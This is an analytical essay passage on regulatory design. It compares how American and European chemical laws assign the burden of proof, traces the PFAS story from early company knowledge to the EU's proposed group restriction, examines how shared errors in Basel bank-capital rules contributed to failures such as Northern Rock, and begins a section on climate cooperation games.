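Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a chemical. Suppose a chemical earns its maker 10 million euros a year and a thorough set of tests costs 2 million. If the authorities must prove harm, the maker has a reason not to test, because it would be paying 2 million for results that might end its sales. If it needs the results before it can sell, every year without them costs it 10 million.

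A legislature can also split the burden of proof by requiring companies to supply the data and authorities to show that the data justify a ban.

### America's law of 1976

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it left some 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests on one, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. This was hard to show without tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had banned or limited only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Makers of new chemicals had to notify the agency 90 days before production, but only about 15% of their notices contained any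 health or safety test results.

The best-known failure was the EPA's attempt to ban asbestos. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most asbestos products, but two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The act required the "least burdensome" remedy, and the agency had worked out the effects only of a ban and of doing nothing, not of the options in between. The judges also objected that the agency had not adequately considered the dangers of substitutes, and that for some products the ban would cost industry $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years.

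The judges had a point about substitutes, as the later history of PFAS shows. But their reading of the act required the EPA to analyse every milder option before it could ban anything, and for more than 25 years the agency restricted no other existing chemical under the same provision.

In 2016 Congress dropped the law's "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and required the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before it could be sold. It also told the EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority existing chemicals under way and to finish each within three and a half years. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some users up to 12 years to stop.

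Even under the reformed law, evaluations will be slow if the EPA does only the minimum. If one in a hundred of the original 62,000 chemicals needed a full evaluation, the agency would take about 108 years to finish.

### Europe's "no data, no market"

The EU's REACH regulation (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) took effect in 2007. It draws heavily on three decades of American experience, according to Applegate's *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH*. *Post Legislative Guidance and European Chemicals Regulation under REACH* (Vaughan, 2014) quotes one of the EU commissioners who oversaw its drafting, who called it "possibly the most controversial and complex piece of legislation in European history".

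Registration applies to existing as well as new chemicals. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must send data on it to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and larger volumes require more data. Companies had until 2010 to register most existing chemicals made in the largest volumes, and until 2018 to register those made in the smallest. In the evaluation stage, ECHA checks a share of the registration dossiers, and national authorities look more closely at suspicious substances and can demand further tests.

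Authorisation is for "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer. Once the EU puts such a substance on the authorisation list, its use ends on a set date unless a company obtains permission for a specific purpose. Restriction covers everything else. A national authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, makes the case for a limit or ban. Two expert committees assess it, and the Commission and member states decide.

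| Law and procedure | What somebody must show | What happens if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| US, existing chemicals, 1976 law | The EPA must show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy | Sales continue |
| US, new chemicals, 1976 law | The EPA must find grounds to object in time | Sales begin |
| US, new chemicals, since 2016 | The EPA must reach a finding on the risk | Sales wait |
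| EU registration | The company must submit data | The company may not sell |
| EU authorisation | The company must show that it controls the risk, or that the benefits are greater and no suitable alternative exists | Use ends on the set date |
| EU restriction | The authorities must show an unacceptable risk | Sales continue |

"No data, no market" is a penalty default that needs no new political will, because legislators adopted it before anyone knew which chemicals would cause problems. Authorisation works much like the ozone treaty's exemptions for inhalers. But restriction, the procedure that matters most for PFAS, leaves the burden of proof with the authorities.

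Registration has gaps too. Polymers and substances made in small volumes are exempt, and ECHA checks dossiers for completeness when they arrive but examines the quality of the data in only some. The European Court of Auditors (2026), in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS*, concluded that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the dangers of most PFAS, and that "no data, no market" had largely remained theory for these chemicals.

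### How far REACH is experimentalist

In 2015, the political scientist Katja Biedenkopf examined whether REACH is a case of experimentalist governance and found that it has experimentalist features but does not fit the model throughout.

REACH resembles the experimentalist cycle. Companies judge the risks of their own substances and choose how to control them. National authorities decide which chemicals to investigate, and experts from other countries review their work in ECHA's committees. ECHA issues guidance, which it can update more easily than legislators can amend the law, and the Commission must report every five years on how REACH is working.

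Chemical regulation, however, offers fewer chances to compare approaches than water policy does. When two river authorities try different ways of reducing fertiliser pollution, they can compare results because both monitor the state of the water. Companies that register the same chemical normally submit one shared set of data, so there are seldom two approaches to compare. Bans follow a one-way procedure, from proposal to opinion to vote.

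The regime also revises its rules slowly. In 2022 the Commission published a roadmap of planned restrictions on groups of chemicals, including flame retardants, bisphenols and PFAS. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, reviewed the roadmap's progress jointly with the European Environmental Bureau and found nearly two thirds of the 22 files effectively stalled.

Jurisdictions learn from each other, though Europe took three decades to draw on the American experience. *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate* (Heyen 2012) discusses whether REACH might spread in turn through the "California effect", in which exporters adopt the strict rules of a large market and then have less reason to oppose them at home. The American reform came ten years after the EU adopted REACH.

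### What the makers of PFAS knew

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. These bonds make PFAS resistant to heat, water and grease, so manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, rainwear and firefighting foam. According to the auditors, about 10,000 PFAS are known, and industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them.

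Most of the early history concerns two of them, PFOS and PFOA. 3M made PFOS, which went into its Scotchgard fabric protector and firefighting foam, and DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon. Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff analysed old company documents in 2023 and found that DuPont had evidence by 1961 that such chemicals enlarged the livers of rats. In 1978, monkeys died in tests of PFOS for 3M.

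The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to promptly report any evidence of a substantial risk to the EPA. 3M told the agency in 1998 that PFOS was in the blood of the general population. The EPA learned much of what DuPont knew only after 2000, when a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill obtained company papers and passed them on to the agency. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding evidence since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

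For more than twenty years, PFAS makers had a reporting duty like those Casper and colleagues recommend for AI companies. It didn't work because the regulator had no independent way to find out what the companies had left out.

Leaded petrol is another case besides PFAS. According to the European Environment Agency, its makers had a virtual monopoly on research into its effects from 1925 until the 1970s. They also described the usual level of lead in people's blood as "natural", and therefore safe.

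### Why nobody can recall them

Suppose a factory releases 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and a tenth of the total in the environment breaks down each year. The total levels off at about 1,000 tonnes, and if the factory then closes, half of that is gone in about seven years. If the pollutant never breaks down, 5,000 tonnes build up in fifty years, and all of it remains after the factory closes. Some PFAS change in the environment, but typically into other PFAS that last.

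Revising rules in time is therefore unusually hard for PFAS. Regulators can prevent the harm from any particular tonne only before its release, although it may take decades to reach drinking water. A regime that waits until the chemical appears in the water is too late to prevent harm from the PFAS already on its way there.

Contamination also makes it harder to set a safe limit. The auditors describe the EU's limits on PFAS in food as a compromise between health and the food supply. NewsIreland.EU's *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (2026) reports their finding that someone could exceed the tolerable weekly intake by eating 7 grams of anchovies or three eggs containing the legal maximum.

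People lose PFAS from their bodies if their exposure falls. The PFOS level in a person's blood halves in roughly three to five years, and the average level in Americans fell by more than 80% in the two decades after 1999.

### The voluntary phase-out and the replacements

That fall followed a phase-out in which companies acted largely by agreement. 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight large companies, including DuPont, to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals by 95% by 2010 and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. No American ban preceded either step. The phase-out removed two well-studied chemicals from American products faster than a rule that industry could have challenged in court would have. It did not bind companies elsewhere, and Chinese production of both chemicals rose as American output fell.

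But the companies replaced the old chemicals with similar ones. 3M turned to PFBS, which has the same basic structure as PFOS but a shorter carbon chain. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, and the EPA allowed production in 2009 on condition that the company limited its releases. Researchers later found GenX in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington. In 2019 and 2020 ECHA added both replacements to its list of substances of very high concern.

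When regulators ban one chemical at a time, they learn a lot about that chemical, and then companies switch to one that has hardly been studied. If the replacement turns out to be harmful too, toxicologists call the switch a regrettable substitution. The European auditors say this often happens when the EU restricts a single PFAS.

If each replacement has an independent 50% chance of being as harmful as its predecessor, an average of one more harmful chemical will be used before a safe one is found. If the chance is 80%, the average is four. If each took as long to restrict as PFOS did, people would be exposed for more than a century. This estimate assumes that regulators don't use evidence about one chemical to assess the next. They can shorten the sequence by treating evidence against one chemical as evidence against others in the same family.

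### Years from warning to rule

| Substance | Early warning | Binding rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898: a British factory inspector reports that the dust harms workers | 1999: the EU adopts a ban on nearly all remaining uses | 101 |
| Lead in petrol | 1925: senior American public health scientists object | 1973: the United States sets limits | 48 |
| PFOS | 1978: monkeys die in tests for 3M | 2006: the EU restricts it | 28 |
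| PFOA | 1981: DuPont has evidence that it passes from mother to baby | 2017: the EU restricts it | 36 |

The totals depend on the dates chosen. Ending the asbestos count in 1931, when Britain set dust controls for asbestos factories, would reduce it from 101 years to 33. Ending the other count in 1996, when the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles, would raise it from 48 years to 71. The warnings counted here all proved right. They are easy to find in hindsight, but officials at the time also had to deal with warnings that came to nothing.

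Only the company knew of the danger from PFOS for 20 years before it came to the EPA's attention, and the EU took eight more years to restrict the chemical. For PFOA, the two periods were about 20 and 16 years. So the slowest part of the response was the authorities noticing the danger, and a faster committee procedure would have saved at most a few years.

### Restricting the whole family

The procedure is still slow. The auditors found that the EU needs five years on average to restrict one PFAS. If officials ran ten procedures at a time, restricting 1,400 substances would take 700 years.

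In January 2023 the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting all PFAS that do not break down, in all uses. Because the case rests on their shared persistence, the authorities don't have to prove that each chemical is toxic. The European Press Prize's *The Forever Lobbying Project*, about a journalists' investigation of the industry's campaign against the proposal, gives an estimate that more than 4.4 million tonnes would be emitted over 30 years without a restriction. The proposal exempts uses that have no alternative, for up to 12 years in the hardest cases, such as medical implants.

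REACH gives ECHA's risk committee nine months to deliver its opinion and the socio-economic committee twelve, but the PFAS restriction has taken longer (De la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*). More than 5,600 comments arrived between March and September 2023, and the five countries published a revised report covering eight additional sectors in June 2025. The risk committee adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026, confirming the hazards and finding existing rules insufficient. The socio-economic committee agreed a draft eight days later and received another 3,511 comments, more than 1,000 of them from Germany and about 600 from Japan.

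The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, nearly five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados "químicos eternos"* (2026) reports that the opinion supports a ban with specific exceptions. The legislation is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The Commission has to draft it before the member states vote.

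Companies would have emitted more than half a million tonnes of PFAS between the proposal and the final opinion, at an average of about 147,000 tonnes a year. A quicker decision would have prevented only part of that, because companies need time to change their products. The proposal allows an 18-month transition after the rule takes effect. If the rule took effect at the end of 2027, the longest of the original exemptions would run until about 2041.

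### The case against a group-wide ban

Manufacturers object that PFAS differ too much for one rule. They want separate treatment for fluoropolymers such as Teflon, whose molecules they say are too large to enter living cells. A regulator who ignores such differences could ban useful substances on suspicion alone. Supporters of a single rule reply that factories can release smaller, more mobile PFAS when they make fluoropolymers, and that the plastics themselves remain as waste. This supports restricting fluoropolymers, but it also supports strict emission limits at the factories, which would cost users less than a ban.

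The second objection is that some uses have no substitute yet. The law firm Covington reports in *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) that the two committees recommended removing or shortening many of the exemptions the five countries had offered, including ones without an end date, and that this affects medicines and medical devices. The committees' approach resembles the ozone treaty's treatment of asthma inhalers and has the same danger, that a patient may need the device before the substitute is ready. The socio-economic committee partly allowed for this by recommending a temporary exemption for all uses in the eight sectors it had not examined in detail.

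A team at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment held that European regulators had already minimised the toxic risks of chemicals. Millstone and Clausing (2023) dispute this in *Reasons for Reinforcing the Regulation of Chemicals in Europe*, citing evidence on tumours, among other things. *The EU's Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability* warns that the Commission's plans for revising REACH could burden companies with extensive new requirements.

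Estimates of the cost of PFAS pollution are large but inconsistent. A study for the Commission, published in January 2026, puts the cost of pollution and illness at €440 billion or more by 2050 (Weizman 2026, *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050*). *'Forever chemicals' could cost Europe up to 1.7 trillion euros by 2050* (AFP 2026) compares the highest figure, €1.7 trillion, with €330 billion if production and use stop. But the estimates above €1 trillion assume much more ambitious clean-up, so the fairer comparison is between €440 billion and €330 billion. *Environmental remediation of PFAS could cost €1.5 trillion says European Commission report* (Food Packaging Forum 2026) accordingly puts the saving from a complete ban by 2040 at €110 billion.

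Even with a ban, three quarters of the cost would remain because the chemicals are already in the soil, the water and people's bodies. NewsIreland.EU separately estimates health care costs alone at €52 billion to €84 billion a year. That would exceed €440 billion within nine years, so the two estimates must cover different things. The €110 billion saving also doesn't account for what companies and their customers would pay to do without PFAS, which the Court of Auditors did not examine either.

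Enforcement is a bigger weakness in the proposal than it appears from either side's figures. The socio-economic committee doubted whether authorities could enforce the extra conditions on exempted uses. According to the auditors, a third of the 27 member states carried out no checks aimed at PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

### What the wait has done to smaller measures

A Commission spokesperson defended the pace in November 2026, telling reporters that a ban on more than 10,000 substances needs "a measured pace for a thorough assessment" if it is to survive legal challenge. After *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, it is reasonable to fear that the ban could fail in court. The auditors want the Commission to speed up the decision, aiming for 2027, and to shorten the procedures for chemicals generally by 2029.

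They also found that nobody has started a new EU procedure against any particular PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. The broad proposal has replaced narrower ones that might have come sooner, and meanwhile companies may keep selling any PFAS the EU has not yet restricted.

Some member states have acted ahead of the EU. France has banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing since January 2026. Other governments can now see which substitutes French shops sell and whether customers accept them, years before an EU-wide ban takes effect. But PFAS travel through rivers and air, so a country that bans them in its shops will still receive some from its neighbours.

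## When all regulators share the same mistake: bank capital rules

Other governments can learn from France's early ban on PFAS only because most of them have not banned the same products, so the results can be compared. Before 2008, bank regulators shared information, reviewed one another's work and left a great deal to local judgement. But nearly all of them wrongly assumed that house prices would not fall across a whole country and that a sound bank could always borrow. Their failure is therefore a test case for the condition that regulators' errors be independent.

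### What capital is for

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses first. A bank that lends £100, using £4 of capital and £96 of borrowed money, can lose £4 and still repay its depositors. Shareholders usually earn more on each pound they put in if the bank borrows more. Bankers therefore tend to hold less capital than the public would like, so regulators set a minimum.

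In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, agreed on an international minimum for bank capital. The committee cannot make law, so governments and regulators write its standards into their own rules. Under the first accord, Basel I, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-adjusted assets. A loan to a company counted in full. A home loan had a "risk weight" of 50%, meaning it counted at half its value, so 100 lent against homes needed 100 × 50% × 8% = 4.0 of capital.

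### Leaving the details to others

Three sets of financial rules from the years before the crisis attracted scholars of experimentalist governance, or of "new governance", the broader family that includes it.

In 2001 the EU began using the Lamfalussy process to regulate securities markets, and it soon extended the process to banks and insurers. Legislators agreed only on framework laws, and the Commission filled in the details on the advice of committees of national regulators. The regulators also wrote guidance and compared their practice. Elliot Posner wrote the chapter on the process in the book that Sabel and Zeitlin edited in 2010.

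In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised firms by principles. One required a firm to maintain adequate financial resources, and the firm had to work out what that meant for its business. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, reported that supporters considered the approach flexible and good for innovation, while critics considered it lax.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks with approved models calculate their own risk weights. The reasoning was that a bank knows its borrowers better than officials do. Weber's *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* treats these models as a case of new governance. According to the Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, the number of risk weights for a large bank rose from five to hundreds of thousands, and the system was "essentially self-regulatory"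 once a regulator had approved a model.

### From 4.0 to 1.2

For home loans, the Basel II formula comes down to this:

capital = loss on each defaulted loan × (default rate in a terrible year − default rate in a normal year)

The bank estimates its normal default rate and the share of each defaulted loan it will lose. The formula converts the normal rate into one that should occur only once in a thousand years. If 1% of borrowers default in a normal year, the once-in-a-thousand-years rate is about 11%. The bank needs enough capital to cover its losses on the extra 10% of loans that default. If it expects to lose 12% of each defaulted loan, it needs 1.2 of capital for every 100 it lends, a risk weight of 15%. If it expected to lose 40%, it would need 4.0, as it did in 1988.

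House prices largely decide which figure is right. Suppose a bank has lent 90 on a house that cost 100. It loses about 12% of the loan if it sells the house for 79, and 40% if it sells for 54. Banks estimated these losses from their own records, and Basel II required only five years of data on home loans. British house prices had at least doubled between 1997 and 2007, so a British bank's recent records contained no slump. The Basel Committee saw the danger and told banks to estimate losses for a downturn, with a minimum of 10%, but that minimum would have made no difference in the example because both losses are above it.

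All banks also used the same assumption about how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, because the Basel Committee fixed that number in the formula. If the committee had assumed a link twice as strong, the same bank with the same records would have needed about 2.6 of capital instead of 1.2.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a building society, a lender owned by its savers and borrowers, until it became a bank in 1997. By 2007 it was Britain's fifth largest mortgage lender, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). On 29 June 2007 the FSA approved its Basel II model. Milne and Wood (2008), in *Shattered on the Rock?*, quote its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, as saying that the risk weight on its home loans fell from 50% to 15%, as in the example.

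The drop was smaller across the whole bank because other loans changed less. A blog post, *Northern Rock* (2007), quotes the half-year results, in which risk-weighted assets fell from £33.9 billion to £18.9 billion. At 8%, this reduced the basic capital requirement from about £2.7 billion to £1.5 billion. On 25 July the bank raised its interim dividend by 30.3% and spoke of returning more money to shareholders over the next few years.

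The Treasury Select Committee's *Fifth Report* describes how the BBC reported on the evening of 13 September that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and how queues formed outside the bank's branches the next day. The FSA had approved the model eleven weeks earlier.

Northern Rock failed because it could no longer fund itself. Savers' deposits and similar retail money had fallen from 63% of its funding in 1997 to 22% in 2006. It raised most of the rest by borrowing in financial markets and by selling securities backed by its mortgages, and it had to keep selling new securities as old ones came due. Investors stopped buying them on 9 August, and the bank found no buyers for the roughly £5 billion more it had planned to sell on 17 September. The low risk weights don't explain the failure, because the dividend was not payable until late October and none of that money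 had left the bank when the run began. Its borrowers were also still paying, with arrears at less than half the industry average.

Northern Rock's managers had tested 20 bad scenarios. Fifteen involved a shortage of cash, but in none did every market close at once and stay closed. The FSA reviewed the tests in May and told the bank in July that it was unhappy with them, after it had approved the bank's model. Adam Applegarth, the chief executive, understood the FSA to be asking mainly about borrowers' defaults, for example after a 40% fall in house prices. The official rule on cash did not address a long market closure either, because it aimed to cover only the first week of a crisis.

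Unlike banks, building societies had a legal limit on how much they could borrow in the markets. Northern Rock escaped it by becoming a bank. The head of the Building Societies Association told Parliament that Northern Rock would not have come to its "sticky end" if it had remained a society. The limit was crude and came from an older regime, but it would have prevented the failure without anyone having to foresee the events of August 2007.

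### Why comparing notes did not help

Peer reviewers are good at spotting outliers. If nine banks expect to lose 12% on a defaulted loan and the tenth expects 2%, reviewers will question the tenth. If all ten expect 12% and the actual loss is 40%, no estimate will stand out for them to question.

Adding participants does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each bank's estimate is typically wrong by 5 points, combining an error of 4 that is its own with an error of 3 that all banks share. (Independent errors add as squares, and 16 + 9 = 25.) Averaging ten banks' estimates reduces the typical error to about 3.3, and averaging a hundred reduces it to just over 3, but no number of banks can bring it below 3. Averages of larger groups also look more reliable, because they vary less from one group to the next.

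The Lamfalussy committees were also handicapped by their aim of making national practice more alike. They therefore looked for countries that applied a rule differently, but they had no particular reason to ask whether the rule was right. The Basel Committee consulted the public three times before it agreed on Basel II, but this did not help, because most of those with the expertise to comment were banks, which expected to need less capital.

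Ben Bernanke shared the belief about house prices. In 2005, when he was President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser and soon to be chairman of the Federal Reserve, he dismissed a question about a slump by saying, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis," according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. American house prices later fell by about a quarter.

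But not everyone made the mistake. Investors began selling Northern Rock's shares in mid-May 2007, well before those of other banks. Ford, a Canadian law professor, cites a *Financial Times* report that British authorities had identified the danger the bank posed in a "war game" in 2004. Some investors, and perhaps some people within the regulators' circle, had noticed the danger, but no procedure obliged anyone to act on a minority view.

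### The diagnoses of Ford and Black

In *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty*, Ford (2009) calls the capital rules "virtually a laboratory experiment" in how decentralised regulation fails. Her judgement carries some weight because she was an advocate of new governance. Her main point is that the exchange of reasons among participants works only if some of them want to object, and in a boom the banks, their customers and the officials all gain from carrying on. She concludes that regulators must deliberately build disagreement into decentralised regulation.

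Her other, simpler explanation is that regulators handed decisions to firms because the firms knew more, and then did not employ enough people to check them. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the biggest investment banks set their own capital with models like those of Basel II. The division that supervised five of them had seven staff and completed no inspections in the 18 months before one of the five, Bear Stearns, collapsed. The FSA division that supervised large retail banks lost about 20 people between 2004 and 2008, while it was introducing Basel II. The Independent reported that the FSA's own auditors found that supervisors had not followed up on the weaknesses in Northern Rock's business. The FSA's board nevertheless reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*.

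Ford reasonably thinks the crisis does not refute new governance, because financial regulation contained only pieces of it. Basel II gave local units freedom, but reporting was limited and nobody revised the rules in time. However, defenders can blame missing pieces for almost any failure, and a regime that works only when every piece is in place is a risky choice for a danger that regulators have only one chance to prevent. Ford also doubts that new governance is always the wisest response to deep uncertainty, at least in the short run.

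In *Paradoxes and failures*, Black examined four techniques: regulating by principles, concentrating supervision on the biggest risks, supervising firms' own control systems, and enlisting outsiders. She found that in practice regulators could be out of touch or indulgent and focused too much on systems and procedures they could audit. Enlisting outsiders could also create new weaknesses. For example, regulators used credit rating agencies' ratings to set capital requirements, so when the agencies overrated mortgage securities, banks in many countries held too little capital at the same time. Black asks for a better understanding of how regulators and firms actually think and behave rather than a return to rigid commands.

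In two other diagnoses, the problem was not ignorance. *The governance of financial regulation* (2010) argues that senior policy-makers saw the damage their policies were doing in the decade before the crisis and kept those policies anyway. On this view, the missing condition was timely revision, and more independent opinions would have changed little.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans after 2007. German supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans whose capital requirements were set by the models with loans still under the old rules. The models predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Yet the banks charged higher interest on those same loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the supervisor. Banks share this kind of error because they have the same incentive to understate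 risk, and giving them more varied data would not remove it.

### Romano's case for diversity

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School draws a different lesson, that regulators should not all have the same rules. In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), she argues that the Basel weights steered banks all over the world towards mortgage-backed securities. Under a 2001 American rule, banks had to hold $4.00 of capital for every $100 of home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of the highest-rated securities made from such loans. The incentive also reached banks outside the United States, which just before the crisis were behind $412 billion of the $714 billion in dollar borrowing that commercial banks had arranged through vehicles holding such assets. When American borrowers defaulted, European banks also suffered losses.

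Lall (2009) calls Basel II an underlying cause of the crisis, but most European banks adopted it only in 2007 or 2008, and American commercial banks had not adopted it at all. This timing weakens Lall's explanation but not Romano's, because the earlier rules already favoured mortgages.

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Roberta Romano proposes letting a country apply to depart from the Basel standards. Other countries' regulators would review the proposal and, if they approved it, monitor its effect on the world's financial system. They could withdraw permission if the danger to that system grew. This is close to the experimentalist cycle, so Romano, the best-known critic of uniform bank rules, wants more experimentalism, with real differences between countries' rules to compare.

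The usual reply is that governments harmonised the rules to stop countries from loosening them to help their own banks, a danger that *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* describes. Romano's review procedure is meant to prevent that, but the reviewers can share the regulators' mistake. In 2005 they would probably have approved a proposal to halve the capital required for mortgage securities, because they believed what everyone else believed. Diversity also protects only if failures stay within one country, and a country with cautious rules still suffers when its neighbours' banks collapse. So her proposal would help regulators find out sooner which rules are wrong, but it needs a common minimum that doesn't depend on the reviewers' beliefs.

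### A second measure that ignores the models

Basel III, first agreed in 2010, raised the minimum for shareholders' equity, the highest-quality capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It added a 2.5% buffer that banks may run down in bad times if they restrict dividends and bonuses. Banks must also hold enough cash, or assets they can sell quickly, to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

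The most interesting addition is the leverage limit, which requires a bank to have capital of at least 3% of everything it owns, whatever the risk weights. In 2017 the Basel Committee also added a floor, so a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The table shows the minimum capital for 100 of home loans, excluding buffers.

| Rule | Risk weight | Capital needed |
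|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 50% | 4.0 |
| Basel II, standard weight | 35% | 2.8 |
| Basel II, Northern Rock's model | 15% | 1.2 |
| Basel III, leverage limit | None | 3.0 |
| Basel III, floor for a loan of 60–80% of the home's value | 21.75% | 1.7 |

The leverage limit is a poor measure of risk. A bank that must hold the same capital against a safe loan and a dangerous one may prefer the dangerous one, which pays more. Risk weights correct this but fail when the models behind them are wrong. Since the two measures fail for different reasons, using both gives some of the independence that ten regulators with the same model lacked. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, thought Basel III still neglected how similar the big banks had become.

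Regulators also began to run regular stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. These tests only cover the crises that regulators think of. In July 2011 European regulators tested 90 banks against a scenario in which no European government defaulted, although Greece was close to default. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably but needed a rescue in October. The Cato Institute complains that the Federal Reserve, whose own forecasts had failed, now tells banks how to build theirs. If so, the banks' forecasts will repeat the Federal Reserve's mistakes in addition to the banks' own.

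### Reviewing the reviewers

In 2009 the G20, the group of the largest economies, set up the Financial Stability Board, whose members agree to peer reviews in which teams from other countries examine how they have carried out the agreed standards. These reviews can expose a government that hasn't kept its promises, but they are much less likely to expose a bad standard, because reviewers use the standard to judge each member.

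Joint European supervision goes further. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised more than a hundred of the euro area's largest banks. This is formally a hierarchy, but Jonathan Zeitlin has argued that it works in a more experimentalist way, because mixed teams of central bank and national staff supervise each bank, and supervisors keep revising their common methods based on what the teams find. The head of a team normally comes from a different country than the bank, which makes it harder for a national regulator to protect a national champion.

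These supervisors did find errors in the models. Between 2016 and 2021 they carried out 200 inspections at 65 banks, and their corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion of extra capital. The inspectors came from outside, had the power to demand changes and examined the models, whereas the committees before 2008 had mostly compared rules. But all the teams use one method, so a mistake in it would affect every large bank in the euro area.

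### March 2023

Black warns in a chapter of *Restructuring Global and EU Financial Regulation* that regulators, like generals, can fight the last war. After 2008, regulators concentrated on bad loans and complicated securities. But Silicon Valley Bank in California failed on 10 March 2023 because of bonds backed by the US government or its agencies.

Such bonds were safe in that the borrower would repay. But a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its value if the market rate rises to 4%, because buyers can get more elsewhere. The capital rules were based only on the risk of default, so a bank needed at most $1.60 of capital for every $100 of these bonds, and none for Treasury bonds. A bank that could wait ten years would get its $100 back. Silicon Valley Bank could not wait, because its customers, nearly all with deposits too large to be fully insured, withdrew $42 billion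 in a single day.

Interest rates had been rising for a year, and the Federal Reserve was raising them. Yet long-term rates fell in the severe scenarios it published for its 2022 and 2023 stress tests, as they had in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced the test until 2024, and a scenario with falling rates would have missed its main weakness, its exposure to rising rates. Its supervisors saw problems and had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed, but they were slow to force changes.

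Nine days later the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, which had met its capital and liquidity requirements. Members of the Financial Stability Board reviewed Switzerland and recommended stronger powers for its regulator in February 2024, nearly a year after the takeover.

### The rules in 2026

Final Basel III is still not fully in force nine years after the Basel Committee agreed on it. The EU has applied most of it since January 2025 but postponed the part on trading to January 2027, when Britain's version is also due to start. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, abandoned that draft after banks campaigned against it, and turned to a milder one. In November 2025 they also relaxed the leverage limit for the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged those banks from dealing in government bonds.

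Similar banks therefore face different rules in New York, London and Frankfurt. This is some of the diversity Romano wanted, but it came about through delay and lobbying, and no government had to win its peers' approval first. The Basel Committee reviews national rules but, like the Financial Stability Board's teams, only checks them against the agreed standard.

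## Cooperation on climate when the danger point is unknown

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, wherever it comes from. A country that cuts its emissions therefore pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit, while a country that does nothing, which economists call a free rider, gets the same benefit free. Climate policy is a test of full coverage, the condition that protective measures bind every unit that could cause the harm on its own.

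How much a gap in coverage matters depends on whether the harm grows gradually with emissions or jumps at a threshold. According to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. A country that kept emitting a tenth of the current world total, roughly the American share, would add that 0.1°C in fifty years. That would be serious, but the other countries' cuts would still be worth making. The climate may also have tipping points, such as the loss of a polar ice sheet, beyond which a change continues on its own. If one is close, a single large country's emissions could push the world past it, and the other countries' cuts would not have prevented the disaster.

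### Games with a known and an unknown threshold

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues turned this problem into a laboratory game. Groups of six students received €40 each and played ten rounds. In each round, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which they knew in advance.

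A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the 90% risk, and only if the others paid too. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

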